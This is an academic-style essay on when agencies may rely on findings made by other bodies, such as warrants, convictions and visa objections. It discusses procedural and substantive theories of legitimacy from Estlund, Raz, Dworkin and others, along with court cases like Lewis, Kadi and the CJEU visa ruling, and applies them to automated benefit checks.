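
Legislators may have known that clerks make mistakes and accepted those mistakes in exchange for a rule that is cheap to administer. Sometimes there is evidence that they did, such as the 3 per cent error limit that Congress set for Express Lane eligibility. But if a statute mentions only an "outstanding warrant", it's hard to believe that any legislator meant to accept a 40 per cent error rate from a careless court.

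The argument is also weaker for people who cannot vote. Lucía, an Argentine, cannot vote in Austria or anywhere else in the European Union. Some American states bar people with serious convictions from voting, in some cases for years after the sentence ends, and official registers hold the most findings about these people.

### Procedures that tend to be right

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a decision can bind people even when it is wrong, because it came from a procedure that tends to be right. He calls this view *epistemic proceduralism*. If equal treatment were all that mattered, a country could settle its disagreements by tossing a coin, which favours nobody's opinion. Estlund concludes that people must value votes and juries partly because they do better than a coin. The procedure must also be one that people could accept from any reasonable point of view.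 He adds this condition to keep experts from ruling everyone else, since knowing the right answer doesn't give someone authority over others. On this view, the losers must comply, but they can go on believing that the decision was a mistake.

Solum had already raised a problem for the general idea that a reliable procedure makes its wrong decisions legitimate. A procedure may be accurate overall but much less accurate for one type of case, and someone who loses a case of that type can say they would never have agreed to the procedure.

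The warrant check could face this problem in an extreme form. Suppose the agency pays 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have warrants. Only 95 people are fleeing, all of them among those with warrants. If the computer stops all 1,000 payments, its decisions are correct for 99,095 of the 100,000 people, or 99.1 per cent, but for only 95 of the 1,000 people with warrants, or 9.5 per cent. Tossing a coin for each person with a warrant would have been correct about half the time. Hallett could fairly object that the 99.1 per cent is irrelevant to his case.

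Even if the court had proper grounds for 950 of the 1,000 warrants, the agency's decisions would be no better, because accurately deciding who missed a hearing doesn't establish who is fleeing. Estlund's theory can justify the stopped payments only if the whole procedure, from issuing the warrant to stopping the payment, tends to be right. An auditor could check whether it does, which makes the theory more useful here than most of its rivals.

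The agency might compare itself to a jailer. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Estlund argued that a jailer should normally carry out the sentence of a fair and careful court, even on a prisoner he believes to be innocent. Otherwise every jailer could overturn verdicts on his own judgment. The police officer who arrests Hallett on the warrant is in roughly this position. But the court never ordered anyone to stop his disability payment, so the agency is making its own decision, using the warrant as evidence. Tranter's licensing board would be like the jailer if the judge had banned her from care work as part of the sentence. If the board itself chose to bar everyone with a theft conviction, it has to defend that choice.

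### Letting a decision rest

Lawyers have long joked that a final judgment makes "black white and crooked straight", and Solum cites American judges who repeat the phrase with approval. These judges know that some final judgments are wrong but think that disputes have to end anyway, and there are good reasons for this view. If losers could always reopen a case, a woman who won a house in her divorce could never safely sell it. The richer side could keep litigating until the other ran out of money. A second trial ten years later might also be less accurate than the first, because witnesses forget things and die.

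A judgment binds the people who had a chance to contest it. Solum recounts *Richards v. Jefferson County* (1996), in which the Alabama courts had held that an earlier case about a county tax bound a group of taxpayers who had not been parties to it. The US Supreme Court let them bring their own challenge, despite the county's warning that losing the tax would be disastrous.

Hallett's warrant names him, but it isn't final. The court expected to withdraw it as soon as he appeared, so the agency gives nobody peace of mind by treating it as settled. Tranter's conviction is final, so the licensing board has good reason not to let her argue about the theft again. But no court has decided whether she is still a danger to care-home residents fifteen years later, and the finality of her conviction doesn't settle that question.

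Finality can also preserve an error after the issuing body has corrected it. Suppose the court admits the clerk's mistake and withdraws Hallett's warrant in October, but the deadline for appealing against the stopped payment passed in August. The agency now says that its own decision is final. Its need to plan a budget gives it some reason to say so, but no opposing party has relied on the decision, for example by selling a house. Correcting the error would not require a new trial either, since an official would only have to read the court's order. Because the agency relied on the court's warrant to stop Hallett's payment, it has little excuse for disregarding the court's withdrawal of that warrant.

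### Who authorised the computer?

The theories discussed so far were developed for courts and parliaments. Philosophers who write about automated power have had to ask how much of them still applies when a program decides.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that those with power must normally use it for justified ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it, which usually comes from democratic authorisation. Using power in the right way includes letting someone who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and mount a defence. A sufficiently urgent end can occasionally override the other two conditions. But on his view a good procedure can't by itself justify a decision that has no justified purpose.

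Lazar also sets a *publicity requirement*, that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether the powerful are using their power properly. The state therefore owes its explanations to the community as well as to the person it decided against. Lazar thinks a state that always pursued good ends could hardly count as legitimate if it prevented its citizens from telling whether it was following the rules. Part of his reason is that social relations depend on how their participants understand them, so citizens who can't tell whether officials are treating them as equals are not in an equal relationship.

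Lazar worries mostly about trade secrets and about machine-learned models too complicated for anyone to follow. The warrant check has neither problem, since its program could be one published line that stops the payment if there is a warrant. Anyone can understand that line without knowing whether the warrants are good, because the reasons for them are in court files that the agency never sees. The agency could answer that court files are generally open, so a determined citizen can inspect the court's work and the agency's separately. This access would meet part of the requirement. But reading the program and a few files won't show a citizen how often the agency stops a payment because of a bad warrant. Someone would have to follow a sample of cases through both institutions and publish the result.

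Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish the right to decide from accuracy and public acceptance. They argue that acceptance is an especially poor guide to that right when the systems are automated, partly because people get used to systems they deal with every day.

Stone and Mittelstadt then try three standard theories of what makes a state legitimate, and find that they fit automated systems badly. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, but someone who needs a benefit that only one agency pays can't refuse that agency's use of an automated system. *Public reason* requires the state to justify its basic arrangements on grounds that every reasonable citizen could accept. That may work for freedom of speech, but reasonable people disagree about how many payments may be wrongly stopped in order to stop one correctly. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, because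 it gives people equal influence over questions they will never agree on. Legislatures can set the limits and leave the technical work to experts, much as they regulate insurers without fixing each premium. Since citizens never have perfectly equal influence, such authorisation confers legitimacy by degrees.

They also assume that existing lawful powers need fresh authorisation only if a system changes who holds them or what the holder can do, which is a helpful test for reused findings. The law gave the court power to make Hallett attend a hearing and gave the agency power to decide about his benefits. Connecting the two registers lets a court clerk's typing error stop his rent money, so somebody needs to have authorised the connection. A statute ordering the nightly check would probably be enough. A contract between the agency and a software company would be a much weaker basis, especially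 if the company's programmers decided how similar two names must be to count as a match.

But even clear democratic authority to run the check doesn't resolve Hallett's own complaint, because a properly authorised agency can still stop the wrong person's payment. Stone and Mittelstadt explain why one body rather than another may decide about him, but they also say that democratic authorisation doesn't remove unfairness.

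### Appeals that change little

All of these arguments depend on the procedure doing what it appears to do. Abiri warns that it may not, citing the sociologist Lauren Edelman's finding that organisations can win deference by displaying policies, training courses and review boards that change little in practice. A sham appeal matters to Abiri mainly because it destroys trust once people realise it is a sham. It is a more serious problem for Solum's argument, because if the appeal can't change anything, the person has no reason to feel bound by the result, whether or not they have noticed.

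Abiri argues that a real second look requires that the organisation under review cannot choose which cases the reviewers hear, that the reviewers have a guaranteed right to see the record, and that their decisions lead visibly to remedies and changes of policy. Hallett's tribunal could meet these requirements when reviewing the agency's own conduct and still be useless to him, because the record it sees contains only the register entry. For a borrowed finding, the right to see the record must extend to the court's file, and someone must be able to refer the question back to the court.

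Reviewers have often had a good reason not to check whether a decision was correct. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American courts and legislators could not keep up with the expertise of federal agencies and came to rely on procedure instead. They required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, and even when judges looked at the substance, they often asked only whether a decision was plausible. These procedures grew over time. Revising a single number in the national limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a concise statement.

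A judge who can't evaluate the science of air pollution may have little choice but to check that the agency followed the right steps. Caputo hopes that artificial intelligence will eventually let courts examine the substance again. Reviewing Hallett's warrant takes no such expertise, because the tribunal could ask the court clerk to look at the attendance sheet.

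## Arguments that the finding itself must be sound

If Tom Hallett was in the courtroom when the clerk marked him absent, the state owes him his disability payment, even if he loses a fair appeal. Some philosophers and lawyers start from this thought. They hold that the right to decide depends at least partly on deciding correctly, and that a mistake can wrong someone even when every official has behaved well. They disagree about how much procedure still matters.

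### When to defer

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz argues that authorities can justify subjecting people to their will only by helping those people act on reasons they already have. This is the *service conception* of authority, and its main test is the *normal justification thesis*. The thesis, as quoted in course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that someone normally has authority over a person who "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting the other's directives than by relying on his own judgment. A hiker who wants to be home before dark has reason to obey a guide only if the guide is more likely than she is to find the way.

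Kirby's *The Service Conception* lists two further conditions. The dependence condition is that the authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to its subjects. The independence condition is that the matter must be one where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, the hiker is entitled to choose her own husband even though a matchmaker might choose a better one.

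Raz was writing about directives, and Hallett's warrant doesn't direct the benefits agency to do anything. But his thesis extends fairly naturally to the agency, because the agency lets the court's judgment replace its own. The agency has reasons to pay people who qualify and not to pay people who are fleeing prosecution. It should defer to the warrant register where deferring helps it act on those reasons.

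In the earlier register of 1,000 warrants, 95 per cent of the careful court's 800 warrants were sound, but only 60 per cent of the careless court's 200 were, which makes 88 per cent overall. Suppose an agency official who checks a warrant judges its soundness correctly 80 per cent of the time. The agency would then be right more often if it accepted every warrant than if it checked them all. If it accepted the careful court's warrants and checked only the careless court's, it would be right 92 per cent of the time. On Raz's test, the agency should therefore defer to the careful court but not to the careless one.

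These figures concern only whether the court had proper grounds for the warrant. Only 9.5 per cent of the people named in the warrants in the earlier example were actually fleeing, and an official who read six years of letters to the same address would surely judge that more accurately. So even the careful court has no claim to the agency's deference on the question that decides Hallett's payment. Raz accepted that authority could vary by subject in this way. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he remarked that a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, though it has authority over the same person on other matters.

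The theory also supports giving some findings conclusive force. If the official overrode the careful court whenever she disagreed with it, the agency's accuracy on that court's warrants would fall from 95 per cent to her own 80 per cent. Raz concluded that a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding to it. He left open whether clear mistakes are binding, but pointed out that people can look for them without redoing all the work. For example, if someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the answer is plainly wrong. An attendance sheet with Hallett's signature on it would reveal a mistake of this kind.

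It is less clear whether an authority must only be reliable or whether people must also be able to tell that it is. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes Raz to require that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and criticises the theory on that ground. Kirby finds it hard to tell whether Raz's theory includes such a requirement. If it does, an accurate register that nobody has ever tested gives the agency no justification for deferring to it. The agency could commission a test of the register, but Hallett could not.

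Raz acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible and perhaps too thin. Stephen Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), objects that it offers reasons of the wrong kind. If Hallett would manage his money better by obeying his sister, he has a reason to take her advice, but she doesn't acquire a right to give him orders. This objection allows that soundness may be necessary for authority but not sufficient. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* goes further and argues that Raz's thesis doesn't correctly identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. Like Waldron's argument about voting, this argument would help the agency defend its rule more than its belief that Hallett is a fugitive.

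### The injustice in an honest mistake

Ronald Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, begins with a puzzle about trials. Innocent people have a right not to be convicted, and juries of twenty-five might make fewer mistakes than juries of twelve. But no country pays for the most accurate trials it could hold, and few people think this makes every trial unjust. Dworkin then imagines the opposite extreme, a society that forbids officials to convict anyone they know to be innocent but chooses all its trial procedures by weighing costs against benefits.

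Dworkin finds that society morally inconsistent. It does not allow officials to frame innocent people whenever framing would be useful enough, so it must think that a wrongful conviction does an injury beyond the suffering it causes. He calls the suffering *bare harm* and the injury of being treated unjustly *moral harm*. When a community executes a sick old man whom it wrongly believes to be a traitor, the bare harm may be small, but the moral harm is great, even if nobody ever discovers the mistake. Framing someone is worse than convicting them by accident, but it is very implausible that an accidental wrongful conviction involves no moral harm at all, and an ordinary cost-benefit calculation does not count that harm.

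Avoiding moral harm can't take priority over everything else, or the state could never build a road while any trial could still be made more accurate. People also accept some risk of injustice in their own lives when they sign contracts and trust friends. Dworkin concludes that nobody has a right to the most accurate procedure, but that everyone has two narrower rights: a right to procedures that give moral harm its correct weight, and a right to procedures that weigh it consistently with the rest of the community's law. People will argue indefinitely about the correct weight, so the right to consistency is more useful in practice, and courts can enforce it.

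Dworkin applies this to benefits. Once Congress has said who should receive a benefit, those people have a right to it, and taking the benefit away by mistake is an injustice as well as a loss. He therefore thinks the Supreme Court went wrong in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the disability benefits case, if it weighed only the claimant's material loss against the cost of a hearing. He thinks a court must also weigh the injustice, but he accepts that the government may still win and doesn't say that this claimant should have had the hearing.

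Suppose the agency could check all 1,000 warrants with the courts for $30 each and would catch all 120 unsound ones, and that each wrongly stopped payment causes $200 worth of hardship. The checks would cost $30,000 and prevent $24,000 of hardship, so they would not be worthwhile if only hardship counted. They would be worthwhile if avoiding the injustice of each mistake were worth more than another $50. Dworkin thought people could state such weights only by saying which social gains would justify which risks. If Hallett's state gives motorists a hearing before they pay a $60 parking fine, he can argue that it already places a higher value on avoiding small mistakes than its handling of warrants implies.

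Like Waldron, Dworkin would let a legislature settle such disagreements by vote, but only if citizens face roughly similar risks, or at least if the decision doesn't discriminate against a distinct group. The warrant check may not meet either condition, since it can harm only people who both receive benefits and have warrants, and few legislators are likely to be among them.

In *Bushell v. Secretary of State for the Environment*, another case Dworkin discusses, Britain's environment department held an inquiry into a proposed motorway near Birmingham but refused to let objectors challenge the national traffic forecasts it relied on. The department later conceded that the forecasts were inaccurate because they ignored rising fuel costs, but the House of Lords still upheld the refusal. Dworkin sees no injustice in that, because nobody has a right that the government not build an unwise road.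 His view implies that an agency may shield a finding from challenge much more freely when the decision based on it takes away nothing anyone is entitled to.

ETIAS roughly follows this line when it requires officials to examine the basis for an entry ban for Lucía, who is married, but not for an ordinary tourist. Dworkin's distinction helps explain the difference but may not fully excuse it, because an entry ban can imply that the traveller has done something wrong. Dworkin thought that people might have a special claim to be heard before officials reach discreditable conclusions about them.

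Dworkin's argument also adds to the case for repaying Hallett after the appeal deadline has passed, since an honest mistake remains an injustice.

### The right result by a bad method

Dworkin was confident that punishing someone without a trial would be unjust even if everyone were certain of the person's guilt, but he left open why. In *Procedural Rights*, Christopher Heath Wellman (2015) argues that such punishment need not violate the guilty person's rights. He holds that, special circumstances aside, people have no moral right to particular judicial procedures, which are useful because they protect the innocent.

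*Agents of Our Interests* (Reeves, 2025) recounts an example from Wellman. Someone steals from the treasury of a just society, and the investigators find no suspects. The citizens vote to hold a lottery and punish whoever's name is drawn. Against odds of ten million to one, the lottery picks the thief. Wellman thinks everyone else may complain about being put at risk of wrongful punishment, but the thief has no complaint because he was never at such risk. On Wellman's view, even secret trials could be justified if they were more accurate and efficient.

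According to Wellman, whether an act is permissible depends on the facts, while whether the person who does it is to blame depends on what they believed. Suppose someone pockets a twenty-dollar bill that she thinks is her friend's, but it is really her own. She has behaved badly, but it would be odd for a bystander who knew the facts to stop her. Wellman also argues from symmetry. A flawless trial can still violate an innocent person's rights by convicting them, which suggests that the lack of a flawless trial needn't violate a guilty person's rights.

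David Enoch (2018), in *In Defense of Procedural Rights (or Anyway, Procedural Duties)*, doesn't find the symmetry even initially appealing. He also denies that a fact-based view of right and wrong rules out procedural rights. To test what someone ought to do on such a view, philosophers imagine asking an adviser who knows all the facts. If an official lacks vital information and asks whether to spend money finding it out, Enoch thinks the adviser should say yes. So there can be procedures that officials really ought to follow. Enoch adds that a right can rest on its usefulness, whereas Wellman seems to assume that it can't.

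A duty to hold a trial might not be owed to the defendant, however, and the two philosophers disagree less about this than their titles suggest. Enoch's title includes "procedural duties" as a fallback in case his argument for rights falls short, and he reports that Wellman may be willing to accept such duties if they don't give the guilty person a right.

Reeves argues that having a right normally includes the standing to look after it. Someone whose friend has forgotten a promise may remind him of it, and a slandered person may demand a correction without waiting for anyone else to notice. A state that delivered correct results but did nothing more would still treat people as bystanders to their own affairs. Hallett could therefore ask the agency to account for itself even if the register never contained a mistake.

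These philosophers disagree about people against whom the state reached the right result. Neither Enoch's reply nor Reeves's makes it acceptable to stop paying someone who isn't fleeing. Wellman's view also leaves more room for appeals than it seems to. Hallett and a real fugitive will both tell the agency that they aren't fleeing, and even if only Hallett has a right that the agency might violate, it has to hear them both to find out which one is the fugitive.

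### Process, participation and results

Political scientists distinguish several sources of legitimacy, and their terms are useful for asking whether one source can replace another. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) separates *input legitimacy*, which comes from citizens taking part and governments responding to them, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from policies that work. Vivien Schmidt's *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) adds *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on whether the process in between is competent, accountable, transparent and open to those it affects.

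Schmidt says input and output can make up for each other. People may accept a disappointing policy they voted for, or a successful one that nobody consulted them about. Good throughput can't make up for a shortage of either, but bad throughput can damage both. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. Schmidt thinks the scandal obscured the Commission's achievements and strengthened opponents' complaints that the EU lacked democracy.

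The Santer affair is good evidence that a bad process can do damage, but it doesn't test whether a good process ever compensates for bad results. Schmidt's claim is also about both what citizens will accept and what deserves acceptance, and evidence for the first needn't support the second. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) introduces two critics, Parker and Steffek, who question the concept's normative foundations and its emphasis on procedure. Schmidt and Wood largely accept the criticism but keep the concept as a tool for analysing institutions.

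Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, apply the same three categories to algorithms in government. In Hallett's case, the vote on the benefits law is input, the agency's letters and appeals are throughput, and payments to the right people are output. But an appeal that restores a payment also improves the output, while a clearer letter that leads to no corrections does not. Schmidt's claim is therefore most convincing for procedures that don't change the results, and it gives no reason to doubt procedures that find and correct mistakes.

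### Whose expertise?

Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that automation can undermine an agency's right to decide anything at all. They explain that the US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. The usual justification for letting agencies exercise so much of that power is that they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. An agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified its power.

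Calo and Citron's main example is the Arkansas home-care system, which recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Until 2016, nurses visited disabled people at home to assess their needs. The state then replaced these assessments with an algorithm, which Calo and Citron say left nearly half of its Medicaid recipients worse off. Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect its errors. The court ordered them to stop using it.

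Lawyers usually respond to such cases by asking how to restore notice, reasons and appeals. Calo and Citron have done this work themselves, but they think it doesn't address whether the agency still has the competence that entitled it to decide. An appeal may not supply that competence. They note that automated benefits systems have often kept no record that would show the reason for a decision, and that people who review such decisions tend to defer to the computer.

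A benefits agency that reads a warrant could reply that it is relying on the court's expertise, much as a health programme relies on a food assistance office's knowledge of a family's income. That reply is good where the issuing body knows more about the question than the body using its finding. But the court may have no expertise on who is fleeing, in which case the agency has given up its own judgment without gaining a better one. Calo and Citron's argument has less force if a statute makes the warrant conclusive, because the agency then had no judgment to exercise. The argument also belongs to a particular constitutional tradition. Calo and Citron recommend that agencies adopt only tools that strengthen the case for having agencies, but they don't want to abolish agencies or ban the technology.

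A checking process can also examine the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) observes that companies selling software to screen job applicants advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the software predicts job performance. Journalists found that one such program gave the same video a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background. But Narayanan also considers the lack of explanations and appeals a root cause of many injustices, especially where agencies use flawed data to accuse people of welfare fraud. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that better data would make appeals unnecessary.

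### One error in many places

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an employer who rejects one applicant for a silly reason does not usually wrong that applicant, since employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. In their view, the moral problem arises when the same algorithm, or different algorithms that use the same data, shut one person out of many opportunities. The systems may pass the standard tests of fairness between groups and still reject the same individuals every time. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that other writers have called this pattern "outcome homogenization" and "blackballing".

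An official finding is data of this kind. When two agencies share one, their errors fall on the same people, and this concentration becomes much greater when more bodies copy the finding. Suppose five bodies decide about the same 100,000 people, and each would get 5 per cent of them wrong. If each makes its own inquiries and their errors are independent, about 22,600 people suffer at least one mistake, but any given person has only about a one in 3.2 million chance of suffering all five. If all five copy one finding that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 5,000 people suffer all five mistakes and the other 95,000 suffer none. Someone turned down by one landlord can try another, but the 5,000 have nowhere else to go, and each may have to win five appeals.

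This is a reason to require a finding to be more accurate as more bodies rely on it. A warrant good enough to bring Hallett to court may not be good enough for the benefits agency, the licensing board and the housing office all to rely on. Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up the pattern, for instance by adding some randomness to the algorithms. That might suit employers, but a benefits agency could hardly ignore warrants at random. It would do better to check some findings itself or get the source corrected. Creel and Hellman's tolerance of isolated arbitrary decisions doesn't easily apply here either, because they were discussing jobs and loans, to which applicants usually have no prior right, whereas the law entitles Hallett to his payment.

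### Who decides what is sound?

No finding is certain, so a state that waited for certainty would never act. It would have to keep paying real fugitives and leave children with parents who might be hurting them. People who argue that findings must be sound therefore have to mean that a finding should be reliable enough for its use. The reliability required depends on the finding's force and on what happens to the person if it is wrong.

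In one of Dworkin's English cases, an anonymous informer falsely accused a woman of cruelty to her children, and she sued a child protection charity for the informer's name. The House of Lords let the charity keep the name secret, because otherwise fewer people would report abuse. A stranger's report may well be false, but it is still a good enough reason to visit the family, though it would be a terrible reason to take the children away without visiting first. Similarly, a careless court's warrant might justify phoning Hallett but not stopping a payment.

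The other objection is that somebody has to decide whether a finding is sound. If the agency and the court disagree about Hallett's warrant, a third body will have to settle the matter under its own rules, and it can make mistakes too. Requiring findings to be sound then seems to lead back to relying on procedure. Raz's test has this difficulty, because the agency and Hallett may each sincerely believe their own judgment is more reliable.

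This shows that nobody can do without procedures, but it doesn't show that procedures make findings sound. People need a thermometer to check whether a child has a fever, but the child's temperature doesn't depend on the reading. The series of checks doesn't have to go on forever either, since an attendance sheet would satisfy almost everyone about whether Hallett was in the courtroom. The objection is much stronger where people disagree about the standard itself. They may never all agree on whether someone who has moved two counties away and ignored three letters is "fleeing", and in such cases the parties may have to settle for a fair decision.

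### An intermediate view

Some people would trust a fair procedure, while others insist on a sound finding. One could also argue that a fair procedure can make up for some weakness in the finding under certain conditions. The argument below is a reconstruction from the positions on both sides, and none of the writers discussed here states it in this form.

1. Taking something from a person who is entitled to it wrongs that person, even if every official followed a fair procedure.
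2. The state may still act on findings that are sometimes wrong, provided that its procedures find and repair enough of the mistakes before they do serious harm.
3. Procedures will find a mistake only if the affected person can detect it, which requires knowing which finding the decision rests on and what that finding says.
4. They will repair it only if the forum that hears the challenge may reopen the finding or send it back to the issuing body, and may ask whether it answers the using body's question.
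5. The repair will last only if the correction reaches the source, and from there everyone who copied the finding.
6. The repair will come in time only if the person can bear the burden of contesting the decision and of living with it in the meantime.
7. The repairs will be enough only if the findings are reliable to begin with, so that few people have to go through this.
8. Procedure can therefore make up for weakness in a finding only where these five conditions, on detection, reopening, correction at the source, burden and initial reliability, all hold. Elsewhere the using body must get better findings, give them less force or stop using them.

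Anyone who thinks a fair procedure makes its result correct will reject the first premise. Solum and Estlund can accept it, since both allow that a binding decision may be mistaken, but they would resist the second premise's requirement of repair. Solum thinks a final judgment can bind someone who had a real chance to be heard, even if nobody ever corrects it, and Estlund requires only that the procedure tend to be right. Estlund would accept the condition on initial reliability, which is close to his own.

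People on the other side will find the second premise too generous. Someone applying Wellman's distinction strictly would say that stopping Hallett's payment was impermissible from the start, and that excellent procedures show only that the officials weren't to blame. Dworkin would probably accept the premise, if "enough" gives the injustice of each mistake its proper weight. Schmidt could accept it too, because a repaired mistake is a better result as well as a sign of a better process. Reeves might complain that the argument makes hearings a remedy for weak findings, when people should have them even if findings are excellent.

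Defenders of finality will dispute the premise about reopening, because they think a warrant or conviction should be challenged in the court it came from. Their argument is strong for Joan Tranter's theft conviction, which she contested at a full trial, but weak for Hallett's warrant. In either case, sending the question back to the court would respect its role.

The premise about detection is probably too strong. An auditor who reviews a sample of cases can find mistakes that nobody has complained about, as the yearly reviews of Express Lane enrolments are supposed to do. The sample shows how common mistakes are, but it identifies only the affected people in it. Unless the agency checks the remaining files, everyone else still has to notice mistakes in their own cases.

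## Court decisions on which findings may be taken as given

How much Hallett can achieve in court depends on how far the judges will examine the official finding behind the decision. Some courts have to accept the finding. Others may check who made it but not whether it is correct, and a few require the body relying on it to prove that it is correct. The wording of the statute usually determines which approach a court takes, though constitutional rights sometimes override the statute.

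### Findings the court must accept

In 1961 George Calvin Lewis pleaded guilty in a Florida court to breaking and entering, apparently without a lawyer. About six months later Florida tried Clarence Gideon on the same charge, also without a lawyer. In 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Gideon's conviction violated the Constitution. The ruling applied to earlier convictions too, but no court had set Lewis's aside by 1977, when police in Virginia arrested him and prosecutors charged him with possessing a gun as a convicted felon.

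In *Lewis v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld Lewis's gun conviction by six votes to three. The statute covered anyone who "has been convicted" of a felony, and the majority read this to require only "the mere fact of conviction", whether or not the felony conviction was sound. Lewis could have asked a Florida court to set the felony conviction aside, or obtained a pardon or the Treasury Secretary's consent, but he had to do so before getting the gun.

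The Court had previously refused to let prosecutors use convictions like Lewis's to lengthen a later sentence or to discredit a defendant's testimony. The majority said those uses depended on the conviction being reliable, whereas the gun laws were a broad precaution. One of those laws even covered people who had only been indicted. Justice Brennan disagreed with this distinction in his dissent. He thought Congress had a rational basis for disarming convicted people only if a conviction was a reliable sign of danger, and that it was a much less reliable sign when the defendant had no lawyer.

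Brennan's objection is strong on evidence, but the majority's rule is easier to defend on timing, because someone who wants a gun can clear his record before buying one. Hallett cannot clear the warrant beforehand, because he learns of it when his payment stops, and he needs the money while he goes to court.

American courts have applied the rule strictly. In *United States v. John MacGregor* (1980), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a gun conviction even though a court had since reversed the earlier conviction it rested on. In a later case that reached the Eighth Circuit, a defendant named Williams argued that five Illinois convictions had become invalid under state law, but the trial judge cited *Lewis* and refused to exclude them. The Fifth Circuit repeated the rule in 2025. Some other federal statutes, including one on repeat drug offenders, expressly let a defendant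 challenge an earlier conviction, and Congress could have done the same for guns.

In a second case, *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a different argument. Connecticut publishes the names, addresses and photographs of people convicted of sexual offences. One of them, called Doe in court, said that he wasn't dangerous and that the state owed him a chance to prove it before publishing his details. Doe had already had a chance to contest the conviction itself, and proof that he was harmless would not have changed the result, because Connecticut published everyone's details, dangerous or not. Its website also said that officials had not assessed anyone's risk. Justice Scalia compared Doe to a fifteen-year-old, too young for a licence, who demands a hearing to show that he is a safe driver.

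Lewis wanted to argue that his conviction was flawed, and Doe that even a sound conviction didn't show he was dangerous. Someone barred from making either argument can dispute little except whether the conviction is theirs.

Doe's case leaves room to challenge the statute itself, because Doe expressly limited his claim to procedure and the Supreme Court gave no opinion on whether the Constitution allowed the rule. Justice Souter pointed out that Connecticut already let judges exempt some offenders after finding that publicity wasn't needed for public safety. This weakened the state's claim that courts couldn't tell which offenders deserved publicity, and offenders who weren't allowed to ask for an exemption might have an equal protection claim. Such a claim is usually much harder to win than a claim to a hearing, and a court that accepted it would have to change the rule for other people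 too.

### One decision, two courts

In 2017, R.N.N.S., an Egyptian, applied for a visa to visit his parents-in-law in the Netherlands. K.A., a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia, applied in January 2018 to visit her children there. The Dutch foreign ministry refused both because another EU country had objected. Each applicant received a standard form with the sixth of eleven boxes ticked, which meant that at least one country considered them a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or some country's international relations. The form did not name the country or specify the kind of threat.

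R.N.N.S. learned during his lawsuit that the country was Hungary. He contacted Hungarian diplomats in several countries and got no explanation. K.A. correctly guessed that hers was Germany. Neither had an alert in the EU's visa database, so they couldn't use its procedure for correcting inaccurate data.

In *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union divided the review of a visa refusal based on another country's objection between the courts of the two countries. The Dutch authorities must tell the applicant which country objected, on which specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of its reasons. They must also name an authority that can explain how to challenge the objection. A Dutch court can check that the authorities followed the consultation procedure and that the objection concerns the applicant, but it can't decide whether the objection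 is justified. Only the objecting country's courts can do that, so an applicant would have to challenge a Hungarian finding in Hungary.

This makes some sense, since a Dutch judge doesn't have the Hungarian file and may know little about the threat, but it asks a lot of a man in Egypt who only wanted to visit his in-laws. The Court of Justice partly dealt with this by requiring the Netherlands to ensure that applicants have a practical chance to exercise their rights before their appeals finally fail. For example, the Dutch authorities could ask Hungary for information or let it take part in the Dutch case. If Hungary still gave no explanation, R.N.N.S. would have a good argument for keeping his appeal open, but the ruling wouldn't entitle him to a visa.

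ETIAS divides responsibility similarly when another country's objection forces a refusal. The judgment interprets the visa rules rather than the ETIAS Regulation, but it relies on the right to an effective remedy in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A court would probably give a traveller like Lucía at least the same information.

### Making the authorities prove it

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, got a European court to examine the basis for a finding by a committee of the United Nations Security Council. In 2001 the committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden. UN members had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and the EU did so by copying the names into its own law. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure against Kadi, mainly because nobody had told him the reasons or let him respond. The European Commission then sent him a summary of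 the committee's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again.

By the second case, Kadi had received reasons and a chance to answer them, and he still won. The press release *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) states that the EU may not impose such measures on him without evidence to substantiate his involvement in terrorism. According to the abstract of *Commission v. Kadi*, a journal article on the case, most of the reasons were specific enough for him to answer, but nobody produced any evidence when he denied them. The judges required a "sufficiently solid factual basis" for the listing and put the burden of proof on the EU authorities, so Kadi did not have to prove that he had never supported terrorists. One adequate reason would have been enough to keep him on the list if the authorities had supported it with evidence.

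The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom wanted much lighter review, because the Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and its members may be unable to share secret intelligence. The judges accepted that some evidence must stay secret, but still required allegations to be proved.

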